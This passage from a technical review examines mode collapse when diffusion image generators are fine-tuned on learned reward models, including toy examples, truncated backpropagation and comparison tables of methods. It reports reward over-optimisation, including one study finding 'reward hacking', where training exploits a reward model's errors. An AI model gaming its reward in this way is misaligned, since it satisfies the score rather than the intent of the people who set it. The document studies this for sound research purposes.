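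The tilted distribution exists only if the average of exp(r/β) under the base model is finite, as Tang (2024) states in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*. If the base distribution is a standard normal and r(x) = x², this average is infinite for every β ≤ 2. The reward-only objective also has no maximum in this example, because the reward grows without limit as |x| increases. Neither problem arises for image rewards, because pixel values are bounded.

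Tang also derives an upper bound on the total variation distance between the tilted distribution and the original data. The bound grows to infinity as β falls, which Tang offers as an explanation of reward collapse. That seems too strong, and the odds argument is the better explanation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound carries no information once it passes 1. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the bound but not the tilted distribution.

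### Two peaks

Everything so far concerns the distribution that maximises the objective. Gradient training guarantees at most that the weights reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the model's distribution at that point can be very different from the optimal one.

Take a generator whose "images" are single numbers. Jena and colleagues use a base distribution of this kind to study sampling, with half the probability in a narrow bell curve around −1 and half in another around +1. Let both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, and add a reward with a low peak at −1 and a higher one at +1:

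r(x) = (1 + 6x + 6x² − 2x³ − 3x⁴) / 8

Here r(−1) = 0 and r(+1) = 1. Between them is a shallow valley at x = −0.5, where the reward is about −0.05.

Reward backpropagation uses the slope of r at each sample. Suppose for now that every starting noise had its own weights, so that each sample could move without affecting the others. A sample near −1 would then move to exactly −1 and stop. The reward is higher at +1, but r first decreases on the way there from −1.

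| Distribution | Share near −1 | Share near +1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Each sample on its own peak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.73 comes from the odds rule. The base shares are equal and the rewards differ by 1, so at β = 1 the odds are e to 1, which gives e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

Climbing, shown in the third row, produces neither the optimum nor a tilt. It keeps the even split between the peaks, which the tilt gives up, but every sample sits exactly on −1 or +1. This removes all variety within each peak and makes the divergence from the base model infinite. Climbing therefore does much worse than the tilt on the KL-penalised objective. It leaves the average reward at 0.50, while the tilt raises it to 0.73 with a divergence of only 0.11.

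(The tilt isn't a guarantee of variety in itself. At β = 0.1 the odds are e¹⁰ to 1, and the lower peak keeps less than one part in 20,000. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that commonly used settings often specify a target with a single mode, so that training collapses even when it works perfectly.)

With private weights, gradient ascent stops at the split. Every sample is at a peak, where the gradient is zero, and moving any sample slightly would lower the reward. The lemma is still correct, since the average reward of 0.50 is well below the maximum of 1, but it doesn't concern which points the gradient can reach.

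Policy gradients, by contrast, don't follow the slope of r, so they can shift mass from −1 to +1 without moving it through the valley. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the expected-reward objective and holds that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse. The paper also finds that, under idealised learning, the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly. An even split between unequal peaks would then not be stationary.

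In practice, policy-gradient training learns only from outputs it has sampled. Liu and colleagues list two separate causes of collapse in that setting: the objective, whose optimum narrows as β shrinks, and local minima in the optimisation. Once the generator stops producing some kind of image, neither the reward nor the KL term provides a gradient from images of that kind, so there is little to bring them back. A run can therefore lose variety even when the tilted optimum for its β retains it.

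### Weights that all samples share

A generator uses the same weights for every initial noise x_T, so an update that improves the picture from one x_T also changes the pictures from all the others. This can break the even split.

The smallest example has two adjustable numbers, a stretch u and a shift v, with

G(z) = u · z + v

Training starts at u = 1 and v = 0, where the output equals the noise. Suppose the reward is the one above and there are only two noise values, z = −0.7 and z = 0.2. The reward's valley is at −0.5, so if each sample moved independently, the left one would go to −1 and the right one to +1.

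With small gradient steps, both samples end at +1. The slope of the reward is about −0.15 at −0.7 and about +1.01 at 0.2. The shift v responds to the average of the two, which is positive, so it moves both samples to the right. The stretch u also increases at first, which pushes the left sample back a little, but not enough to stop it crossing the valley. The left sample would not have crossed on its own gradient alone. Once it is across, both slopes point towards +1, and the steps end at u = 0 and v = 1. This is the constant function of the lemma, which maps every noise to the best output.

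Sharing doesn't always favour the better peak, because the outcome depends on the size of the slopes where training begins, not on the heights of the peaks. If the samples start at z = −0.75 and z = −0.45 instead, the right-hand one is just past the valley, where the slope is only about +0.06, while the slope at −0.75 is about −0.16. The left slope outweighs the right, so both samples end at −1, a complete collapse onto the wrong output. The average reward is 0, whereas two samples climbing independently would have reached 0.50.

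For a neural network one can write the same effect as a formula. After a small step of size η on the noise a, the image for another noise b changes by approximately

η · (∂G(b)/∂θ) · (∂G(a)/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇r(G(a))

Because the network uses the same weights on every input, the product of the two Jacobians is generally not zero when a and b differ. If it were, each sample's reward would increase independently. Features such as saturated colour or a centred subject are easy to add to all pictures at once, and when they raise the score for most noises, the updates reinforce each other.

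The LAION aesthetic predictor scores images along one fixed direction in embedding space, so updates from different prompts should mostly agree. With PickScore or HPSv2, updates add up only where the prompts have something in common. What they share is probably style more than content, though this is a guess from the form of the gradient.

In diffusion models, the split between the peaks can also change in another way. In the toy study by Jena and colleagues, samples at the noisiest steps could still end near either −1 or +1, while late samples could only move slightly around one of them. The early steps therefore determine which peak a sample reaches. Because all steps share their weights, an update meant to polish the final image can also change what happens in the early steps, and a noise that used to lead to −1 may start leading to +1 without any finished image passing through the valley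 between them.

### Limited capacity and finite training

In the lemma, p can be any distribution, but a LoRA run can only reach those that its small matrices allow. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA runs may therefore be unable to reach the point mass, but add that they still lose a great deal of variety.

Whether a restriction protects variety depends on what it forbids. Without the stretch u, the generator in the small example can only shift its outputs, so two groups of samples at −1 and +1 stay two units apart however long it trains. Adding back that one parameter makes total collapse possible. Limiting the number of parameters doesn't reliably prevent collapse, because a constant function is among the simplest things a model can represent.

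*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about language models. Within a limited family of models, those that pass a test most reliably tend to be close to point masses. The filtered model, which always passes and keeps the base model's proportions, lies outside the family. When β is small, optimisation therefore moves towards the near-point masses, the high-reward models it can reach. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction and illustrates it on a toy model. The prediction should apply at least partly to image generators, because the one-image denoiser is so simple.

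When each prompt has its own best image, AlignProp's 800,000 LoRA parameters could not store an arbitrary one for each of several hundred prompts, because they are fewer than the numbers in 49 Stable Diffusion latents. This count is crude, since the frozen network can already draw most things and related prompts can share what the LoRA matrices add. Still, it suggests that a low rank interferes more with reaching a separate point mass for every prompt than with making all the images alike.

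Finally, the lemma doesn't account for the learning rate, the number of updates or the starting weights, which all help determine where a run of a few thousand updates ends. A flat reward curve doesn't show that a run has reached the maximum either. In the two-peak example, the curve levels off at 1 when all the samples reach +1, at 0.50 when they split, and at 0 when they all end up on the lower peak. Someone who saw only the curve and didn't know the maximum possible score couldn't tell which of the three had happened.

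## Reported collapse and its causes

Researchers reported collapse in the first papers on reward backpropagation, but they used the word for very different amounts of lost diversity. In style collapse, the generator still draws what the prompt asks for, but always in the same style. In collapse within a prompt, a bicycle prompt gives nearly the same bicycle from every starting noise, though a landscape prompt still gives a landscape. In collapse across prompts, both prompts give the same picture. Nothing about style follows from the point-mass lemma.

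### One style for everything

Clark and colleagues trained one DRaFT model on just 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, with HPSv2 as the reward. When they prompted it with other subjects, the images had the style it had learned on the animals.

In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with a list of animals and tested on animals they had left out. The average score rose from 5.73 to 8.94 on the training animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 on the others. The second gain is about 96% as large as the first, so little of what the model learned was specific to the training animals. This fits the guess that updates from different prompts have mostly style in common.

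The learned style can also transfer to prompts it doesn't suit. Clark and colleagues' largest model, trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, sometimes drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. They also found that training on HPSv2 generally made images more colourful and less photorealistic. In their benchmark results, training with DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score by 0.089 on painting prompts but only 0.075 on photo prompts. A learned style closer to painting than to photography could explain that gap, although HPSv2 may have less room to rise on photos.

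Jena and colleagues saw the same drift in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL. After DRaFT training on PickScore or HPSv2, the images looked more like cartoons, even when the prompt contained the word "photo". The fine-tuned models also consistently scored lower than their base models on CLIP similarity, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

Clark and colleagues, however, found that training made pictures more faithful to some prompts. Fewer than half of the pictures for "a raccoon washing dishes" matched the prompt before training, and almost all did afterwards. Both findings can be right if training makes pictures follow a prompt's content more closely and its style words less closely. A CLIP score combines the two, so it can't show which one changed.

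### Near-identical images for one prompt

The clearest illustration of collapse within a prompt comes from Jena and colleagues' run on Stable Diffusion XL with PickScore. Before and after training, they generated six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, using the same six starting noises each time. The pose and background varied across the base model's images but hardly changed across the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned images still showed an astronaut on a unicorn, so the prompt still had an effect despite the collapse.

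Jena and colleagues also ran a user study in which 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing two sets of nine images for the same prompt. One set came from DRaFT and the other from the researchers' own sampler, which uses the base model for the early denoising steps and gradually switches to the DRaFT model. Voters found the second set more diverse in 77% to 87% of cases, depending on the generator and the reward. The study didn't compare DRaFT with the base model itself, so it doesn't measure how much variety DRaFT had lost in total. But because the two samplers differ mainly in the early steps, the result suggests that the fine-tuned weights removed much of the variety there.

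Many human evaluations would not detect this kind of collapse. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked crowd workers which image looked better, and 79.2% of the answers favoured AlignProp over Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence about the quality of single images, but a generator that produced the same good image every time for a given prompt could also be preferred.

Clark and colleagues published uncurated samples from models trained on HPSv2 and on PickScore. They describe both models as overfitted to the reward, with less diversity and less photorealism than before.

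### One image for every prompt

Prabhudesai and colleagues report the most extreme case of collapse. When they backpropagated through all the sampling steps, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two training epochs (their comparison runs lasted 100 epochs).

The paper doesn't name the reward used in that experiment, which makes the result harder to interpret. Generating the same image for every prompt is optimal under the aesthetic predictor, but under HPSv2 it would fail even to maximize the reward.

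Clark and colleagues saw the early improvement and later collapse when they trained on the aesthetic score, again with the 45 animal prompts. In one place they describe the end state as a single high-reward image, but that description leaves unclear whether "cat" and "horse" converged to the same image or each to its own.

Outside images, Uehara and colleagues observed an actual point mass. They fine-tuned a diffusion model that generates DNA sequences eight letters long, using a reward model that predicts how strongly a sequence binds to certain human proteins. One of their baselines, which had no KL penalty and corresponds closely to DRaFT and AlignProp, produced the same sequence every time. The average edit distance between two samples fell from 5.3 for the base model to 0.0. Only 65,536 sequences of this length exist, so the optimum is much easier to reach than in a space of images.

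### What the reward contributes

Collapse across prompts lowers the reward only if the reward model takes the prompt as an input. HPSv2 and PickScore both do, and the reported losses of diversity with them are in style and among images for the same prompt.

A prompt constrains only the features it mentions, and only if the scorer can detect them. For example, "an astronaut riding a unicorn" specifies the astronaut and the unicorn but not the pose, background or lighting, so training can change those to whatever scores best.

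Some rewards damage the images without any reported loss of variety. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward, the similarity rose but image quality fell after many training steps. When they rewarded images that JPEG compresses badly, too much training filled the images with fine texture and erased their content, and an octopus was drawn with more than eight arms. A third experiment rewarded strawberries in a bowl of fruit, using a detector's confidence scores and the areas of its bounding boxes. The number of strawberries kept increasing during training because the reward set no limit on them.

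*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where image content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, where images lose variety. It measures diversity collapse by the average distance between images under LPIPS and DreamSim, two neural measures of visual similarity. It measures semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. These scores are weaker evidence, because a model trained on HPSv2 will score well on HPSv2 even if its images have become strange, and the other two scorers may miss some of the same flaws.

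A reward model will overrate some images that are far from its training images and underrate others. These errors matter because fine-tuning moves towards the highest scores, which favours the overrated images.

This kind of selection magnifies even modest errors. Suppose 1,000 images are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring image will on average score about 0.32 above its true quality. Reward backpropagation can search far more than 1,000 candidates, since the gradient can adjust every pixel. The errors probably also grow as the images become less like the reward model's training data.

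The learned reward can be checked against the true reward in the DNA task, where the binding strengths are known, but not for images. Uehara and colleagues' unpenalised model kept producing the same DNA sequence, which had a learned score of 1.0 but a true score of only 0.76. The base model's average learned score was 0.45. If its average true score was about the same, training raised the true score by only a little over half as much as the learned score.

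### Policy gradients lose variety too

Collapse doesn't require the reward's gradient. Liu and colleagues measured it in 2026 under policy gradients on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the flow matching model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their methods included DDPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also ran GRPO with a KL penalty, at β = 0.001.

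For each model they generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, with the same random seeds throughout. Variety within a prompt is the average squared distance between DreamSim embeddings, so identical images would give zero. Coverage is the share of the base model's images that have a close neighbour among the fine-tuned model's images. They rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1. With PickScore as the reward, they found:

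| Generator | Training | Variety within a prompt | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.748 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| SD 1.5 | DDPO | 0.397 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| SD 1.5 | GRPO | 0.380 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| SD 1.5 | GRPO with KL | 0.415 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | None | 0.647 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GRPO | 0.376 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GRPO with KL | 0.401 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

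GRPO removed about half of the variety among images from the same prompt on the older model and about 42% on the newer one. Results were similar with HPSv2 and in a larger test of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 prompts. The images repeated the same breeds, poses and backgrounds. This loss is serious but far from a collapse to a point mass.

Coverage fell much further than variety, especially on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, perhaps partly because the style changed. If every image becomes more saturated, few of the base model's images will have a close neighbour among the new ones, even if the new images differ from one another as much as the old ones did. Jena and colleagues criticise coverage measures for this reason.

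The KL penalty did little at this setting, probably because the tilted distribution it targets is already close to a point mass. GRPO rescales rewards so that each group has a standard deviation of 1. Taken at face value, β = 0.001 then multiplies the odds of one image over another by e¹⁰⁰⁰ when its reward is one standard deviation higher.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the embeddings throughout a GRPO run, and the area they covered shrank steadily. Improvement and collapse may therefore overlap more than they appear to in the DRaFT account of early gains and later collapse. Variety can start falling while the pictures are still getting better, and people may not notice until most of it is gone.

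*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports a similar loss of diversity in flow models trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to flow matching. In its experiments, diversity fell even though the policy's entropy, the usual measure of randomness in reinforcement learning, stayed constant.

The formula for the entropy suggests an explanation. Each sampling step adds Gaussian noise in d dimensions, and the entropy of that noise is

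(d/2) · log(2πe · σ²)

The entropy of a sampling step depends on its noise level σ but not on its mean. If the sampler fixes σ, training can steer every starting noise towards the same picture without changing this entropy. An entropy bonus, a standard way to keep a policy varied, would then be a constant with no gradient. The paper instead defines a perceptual entropy H and fits the reward as −a · exp(H) + b. For positive a, the reward rises as perceptual entropy falls and approaches b as variety disappears.

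These experiments show that collapse can happen without differentiating the reward. They can't show whether the reward model or the objective causes it, because the policy-gradient runs used the same reward models as DRaFT and also maximised an average score, with at most a very weak penalty.

### Faulty reward or faulty objective

Clark and colleagues interpret the collapse on the aesthetic score as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. They consider DRaFT useful partly because its fast optimisation exposes a reward's faults quickly, which helps people build better rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues likewise trace over-optimisation to imperfect rewards. Jena and colleagues instead hold that maximising expected reward itself leads to collapse, so repairing the reward would not prevent it.

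The best available evidence on this question comes from two remedies that Clark and colleagues tried without success. The first was dropout, which switches off a random part of the aesthetic predictor each time it scores an image. An image that exploits a quirk in a few of the predictor's units should then score well only some of the time, but the generator still collapsed, even at a dropout rate of 0.95.

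Jena and colleagues explain the failure in one line. If u stands for the random choice of what to switch off, training maximises the average over both images and choices of u. One can take the average over u first:

r̃(x) = E_u[ r_u(x) ]

The reward r̃ is fixed, so the lemma still applies, as it does to any fixed average of several reward models. For the aesthetic predictor, r̃ may be exactly the original score. This holds if dropout affects only linear layers and the program rescales the surviving units in the usual way. In that case, dropout adds noise to the gradient without changing the objective.

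But the dropout result is less decisive than Jena and colleagues suggest. It counts against one version of the faulty-reward account, in which the collapse depends on quirks of individual units. If the whole predictor scores a certain kind of portrait higher, averaging over dropout won't remove that bias. Clark and colleagues would then also expect a collapse onto such portraits.

The other remedy was a bonus for dissimilar images within a training batch. Comparing all pairs took too much computation, so Clark and colleagues compared each image with its counterpart in the reversed batch. They tried Euclidean distance and LPIPS as measures of dissimilarity, but neither was satisfactory. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch more different, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could produce overly stylised pictures.

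This bonus changes the objective in a way that dropout doesn't, because it depends on pairs of images. Suppose a generator can make image A, with reward 1.0, and image B, with reward 0.8. Let q be the share of A, w the weight on the bonus, and the distance between the two images 1. The objective is

0.8 + 0.2q + 2w · q(1 − q)

Up to w = 0.1, the best choice is still always A. Above that, the best share of A is q = 0.5 + 0.05/w. At w = 0.2 this share is 0.75, and the average reward is 0.95 instead of 1.0. A weak bonus therefore doesn't change the optimum, while a strong one increases variety but lowers the average reward. Jena and colleagues' account predicts this kind of tradeoff.

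The stylised pictures fit Clark and colleagues' account better. LPIPS is also a learned score, and exaggerated styles can raise it without giving the variety a user would want. The LPIPS bonus discourages collapse across prompts but does almost nothing for variety within a prompt. With 45 prompts drawn at random, two images in a batch have different prompts about 98% of the time, so a generator could collect nearly the whole bonus by making one fixed picture for each animal.

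Jena and colleagues have the better explanation of why variety disappears. It disappears under the aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2 and a predictor of DNA binding, which share little except that each scores one output at a time. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on people's comparisons of single images, so neither was trained to measure the variety of a set.

Their account doesn't explain what the surviving images look like. Explaining the cartoonish look, the unwanted detail or the extra octopus arms requires examining the particular reward, as Clark and colleagues propose. Examining the reward is also necessary to explain why collapse sometimes produces one picture per prompt and sometimes one picture for all prompts.

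A better reward could still help preserve variety if it had a flat maximum, like the three-apple detector. Current preference scorers rank nearly everything, and many of their small distinctions between good images are probably noise, but gradient training follows them anyway. A flat maximum would be only a partial fix, since it wouldn't restore variety already lost.

Some of the evidence fits neither account. AlignProp's random truncation stopped the two-epoch collapse without changing the kind of loss. Liu and colleagues found something comparable for policy gradients. In two runs on PickScore, they generated 16 candidate images per prompt. They trained one run on all 16 and the other on the eight that formed the most closely matched group.

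The run with eight images kept more variety (0.582 vs. 0.468) and also reached a higher reward (0.730 vs. 0.536). Both runs used PickScore as the reward model, so a fault in it can't explain the difference. The lemma can't explain it either, because it describes only the optimum, and the two runs differed in which images they learned from during training.

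## What truncated backpropagation does and does not prevent

Truncating backpropagation fixes a numerical problem in long gradients, but training can still end in a collapsed generator. Although random truncation ended AlignProp's two-epoch collapse, the DRaFT experiments suggest that truncation does not prevent over-optimisation. In those experiments, truncating the gradient made the reward rise further in the same number of updates, and models trained through only the last sampling step still lost variety.

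### What the cut removes

A DDIM step has the form x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(x_t), where the noise schedule fixes the numbers a_t and b_t. Its Jacobian is

J_t = a_t · I + b_t · ∂ε_θ/∂x_t

with I the identity matrix. In the sum g_1 + … + g_50 that makes up the full gradient, the term g_t contains the product J_1 · J_2 · … · J_{t−1}. By dropping every term after g_K, DRaFT-K loses the early steps' contributions and the long products of Jacobians together, although later methods show that one can keep the early steps without the products.

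Those products can become very large. If each Jacobian stretched the gradient by 10%, 49 of them would make it about 107 times longer, and at 20% the factor would be about 7,600. Clark and colleagues found that the size of the gradient grew with K. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the gradient of the LoRA weights grew rapidly from about K = 15.

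### Shorter gradients, higher rewards

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with different values of K and scored the results on the HPSv2 benchmark:

| Method | Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 0.2695 | – |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
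| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last one, repeated | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| ReFL | One of the last 20 | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |

DRaFT-5 gained 2.4 times as much as full DRaFT. It also slightly outscored DRaFT-1, so backpropagating through the fewest steps isn't always best per update, though it takes the least compute. Aesthetic scores got worse as K rose above 10.

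Prabhudesai and colleagues give nearly the opposite account. They argue that backpropagating through only a few steps underfits the reward model, while full backpropagation maximises the reward so hard that the model collapses. They chose to draw AlignProp's K uniformly between 0 and 50 because this did best in human evaluations, but that result does not measure how much variety it preserves.

In Clark and colleagues' runs, full backpropagation was the weakest optimiser, and in those of Wu and colleagues it failed to optimise the reward at all without a further modification. Exploding gradients could reconcile these results with AlignProp's collapse. A few badly scaled updates might damage the weights so badly that the image no longer depends on the prompt or the noise. The output would then look like the reward's optimum without having a high reward. A high reward when AlignProp collapsed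 would therefore suggest over-optimisation rather than the damaged weights that a low reward would suggest. If the weights were damaged, truncation fixed a numerical problem that has little to do with the missing KL penalty.

A larger gradient does little harm by itself, because AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Uneven gradients are a bigger problem. One batch with a huge gradient inflates that estimate for roughly a thousand updates at Clark and colleagues' settings, and ordinary batches barely move the weights during that time.

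The DRaFT clipping experiment fits this explanation. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit, and the experiment used limits from 0.001 to 1,000 while training on PickScore. With full DRaFT, the lowest limit improved training substantially and the highest impeded it. With DRaFT-1, the limit made almost no difference. A very low limit probably gives nearly every batch's gradient the same length, so no single batch dominates.

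Gradient clipping narrowed the gap between full and truncated training but didn't close it. Clipping can't correct a gradient's direction, and Clark and colleagues found that the DRaFT-K gradient was nearly at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient when K exceeded 30.

This may sound as if the two methods pursue different goals, but the growing norms could produce it on their own. Suppose the terms that DRaFT-1 drops add up to a vector m times as long as g_1 and at right angles to it. The angle φ between g_1 and the whole sum then satisfies

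cos φ = 1 / √(1 + m²)

At m = 10 the angle is about 84 degrees, even though the sum contains all of g_1. A small update along g_1 would still raise the reward, by an amount proportional to the squared length of g_1. DRaFT-1 can therefore raise the reward steadily while omitting almost all of the true gradient.

### The collapsed generator remains a solution

Every term g_t contains the factor ∇r(x_0), which is zero at a stationary point of the reward. If every image the generator makes, for every prompt and starting noise, lies at such a point, then all 50 terms are zero. Any selection of them is then also zero, whatever K is and however the program randomises or weights the terms.

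A point mass on an image where the reward has a smooth maximum meets this condition. Full DRaFT, DRaFT-K and AlignProp all have a zero gradient there, so none of them would move the generator away from it. If some of the image's pixels are at the edge of the allowed range, the reward's slope need not be zero there, but a program that clips pixel values still blocks the gradient through those pixels. The gradient is also zero for the even split in the two-peak example, because every sample is at one of the peaks.

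A sampler with two steps makes this concrete. Let each step multiply its input by u and add v, so that x_1 = u · z + v and

x_0 = u · x_1 + v = u² · z + (1 + u) · v

where z is standard normal noise. The reward is −(x_0 − 1)²/2, and training starts at u = 1 and v = 0, where the output equals the noise. The full gradient differentiates both steps, while the truncated one treats x_1 as a constant. With small updates, both runs approach u = 0 and v = 1, where the output is 1 for every z.

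Near that point, the truncated run converges half as fast, so its outputs are more spread out after the same number of updates. But the average reward there depends almost entirely on this spread, so the two runs have about the same spread at equal reward, and truncation only delays the collapse in this example.

Truncated and full training can stop at different weights when the images are not at stationary points of r. With a limited set of LoRA weights, a run may stop because the gradients from different images cancel, and whether they cancel depends on which terms backpropagation includes. In the two-step sampler, the full gradient is zero at u = −1 and v = −2, where the outputs are as varied as the noise. The truncated gradient isn't zero there, so truncated training would continue. Truncation can therefore remove a stopping point with varied outputs as well as create one.

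A zero gradient at the collapsed solution also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. A truncated update doesn't account for how the new weights change the earlier sampling steps, and in principle those changes could move the images away from the maximum.

In practice, truncated runs still lose variety. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-1 for both of their overfitted models, one for HPSv2 and one for PickScore. On the 10-point aesthetic score, Wu and colleagues obtained averages of 9.6 with DRaFT-LV and up to 9.9 with ReFL after two hours of training. These scores are implausibly high, even though both methods backpropagate through only a single step. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) suggests that SDO eases gradient explosion by sending the gradient through a shortcut instead of the long chain. However, it reports that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way still produced reward hacking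 and less diverse images.

### Why ReFL has a different gradient

ReFL scores the one-step prediction x̂_0, so its gradient contains ∇r(x̂_0) instead of ∇r(x_0). If the denoiser predicts x* from every noisy state, x̂_0 equals x* and ReFL's gradient is also zero, so the fully collapsed generator remains a stationary point.

ReFL may not preserve the even split between the two peaks, because it can move probability from one peak to the other where DRaFT would stop. An ideal denoiser's one-step prediction is the average of all the finished images that a noisy state could become. In the two-peak example, a state that is equally likely to end at −1 or +1 has a prediction of 0. The reward has a slope of 0.75 there, so ReFL pushes the prediction towards the higher peak at +1. DRaFT gets no gradient because it scores the finished samples, which sit at −1 and +1, where the slope is zero.

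How often this happens depends on the step. Xu and colleagues used only the last ten of 40 steps, when large features such as the layout are probably already fixed, so the effect is more likely to matter for details that can still change. ReFL also keeps updating a generator whose finished images already earn the maximum reward if its predictions a few steps earlier do not. This favours generators whose predictions get close to the final image earlier in sampling.

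### Which steps and features change

Because all sampling steps share their weights, truncated training can also change the early ones. Clark and colleagues tested this by training LoRA weights with truncated backpropagation. They then used the base model for the early sampling steps and applied the LoRA weights only in the last M. The images changed substantially only when the LoRA weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps. In the reverse test, with the weights active only at the start of sampling, using them early also mattered, so what they learned near the end of the chain had carried over to the rest of it.

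Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a related test on AlignProp, switching off the trained LoRA weights for ten steps at a time. The early steps mostly affected the image's content, and the late steps mostly affected its fine detail. Both groups judged their tests from example images, so the results indicate what each part of the chain does but don't measure how large its effect is.

These results suggest that a gradient from the last few steps will change detail and style first. Features that depend on layout are harder to change this way, as Wu and colleagues showed with a reward for mirror symmetry. They divided the average difference between an image and its mirror image by the spread of the image's pixel values, so zero means perfect symmetry. After two hours on four A100 processors, ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRaFT-10 and AlignProp all scored between 0.72 and 0.79. Their own method, DRTune, also trains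 early steps and scored 0.055.

AlignProp often differentiates early steps too, so a missing gradient can't explain its failure on this test. Its updates are slow, so it made fewer of them within the computing budget that all the methods shared. For ReFL and DRaFT-LV, the missing gradients from early steps are a more likely cause.

The best argument for truncation as protection is that a late-step gradient may preserve the base model's layouts and the variety they provide. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the flow matching model FLUX.1-dev, images from ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept layouts similar to the base model's.

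But short training may explain part of it. Liang and colleagues trained for 300 updates with batches of 64, or about 19,000 images, compared with 160,000 in Clark and colleagues' large runs. The models and learning rates also differed, so the number of images is only a rough guide. Still, a layout that remains after 300 updates may be lost after several thousand.

### Keeping the early steps without the long products

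DRTune separates the two things that truncation removes. With its stop-gradient on the network's input, a step becomes

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(sg(x_t))

where sg stands for the stop-gradient. The Jacobian J_t shrinks to a_t · I, and the long matrix products become products of ordinary numbers. Under DDIM, the factor between x_0 and x_t is 1/√α_t, and in flow matching it is exactly 1. An early step then costs no more to train than a late one.

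The same stop-gradient helped methods that backpropagate far into the chain. With it, full DRaFT could optimise the reward, and AlignProp needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar score. Full backpropagation therefore did badly in the DRaFT results mainly because of the Jacobian products, and the early steps are worth training.

LeapAlign keeps one of the discarded Jacobians. The program first samples an image without gradients, then picks two random times k > j from the run. One leap goes from x_k to x_j using a single velocity v, and another goes from x_j to the finished image. Since a leap usually misses its target a little, the program adds the difference back as a constant, so the reward model sees the real image while the gradient follows the leaps:

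∂x_0/∂θ = −j · ∂v(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v(x_k)/∂θ + α · j(k − j) · ∂v(x_j)/∂x_j · ∂v(x_k)/∂θ

The last term describes how a change at time k affects the network's output at time j. The factor α scales this term and is unrelated to the noise schedule. Liang and colleagues got the best results at α = 0.3. At α = 1, which keeps the term in full, the gradient grew much larger and the scores fell.

Wang and colleagues found that scoring real images this way could make the reward drop suddenly during training when the one-step prediction was far from the finished image. The reward gradient is computed at the finished image but then backpropagated through the prediction, which gives a different image.

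Their FlowBP methods address this in different ways. FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge replay the original sampling steps, so the path ends exactly at the real image. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's leaps but combines several velocities in each, which makes the misses smaller. In June 2026 the group compared all these methods on FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, as the training reward:

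| Method | Image scored | Steps with gradient | Jacobians between steps | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 0.302 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | One-step prediction | One late step | None | 0.393 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished image and re-noised copies | The last | None | 0.390 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | One-step prediction | Several, spread out | None | 0.392 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | Finished image | Two, at random | One, scaled down | 0.406 | 67.4 |
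| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | Several, at random | None | 0.408 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | Several, on both sides of a split | One, scaled down | 0.412 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished image | A few in each of two leaps | One, scaled down | 0.413 | 69.9 |

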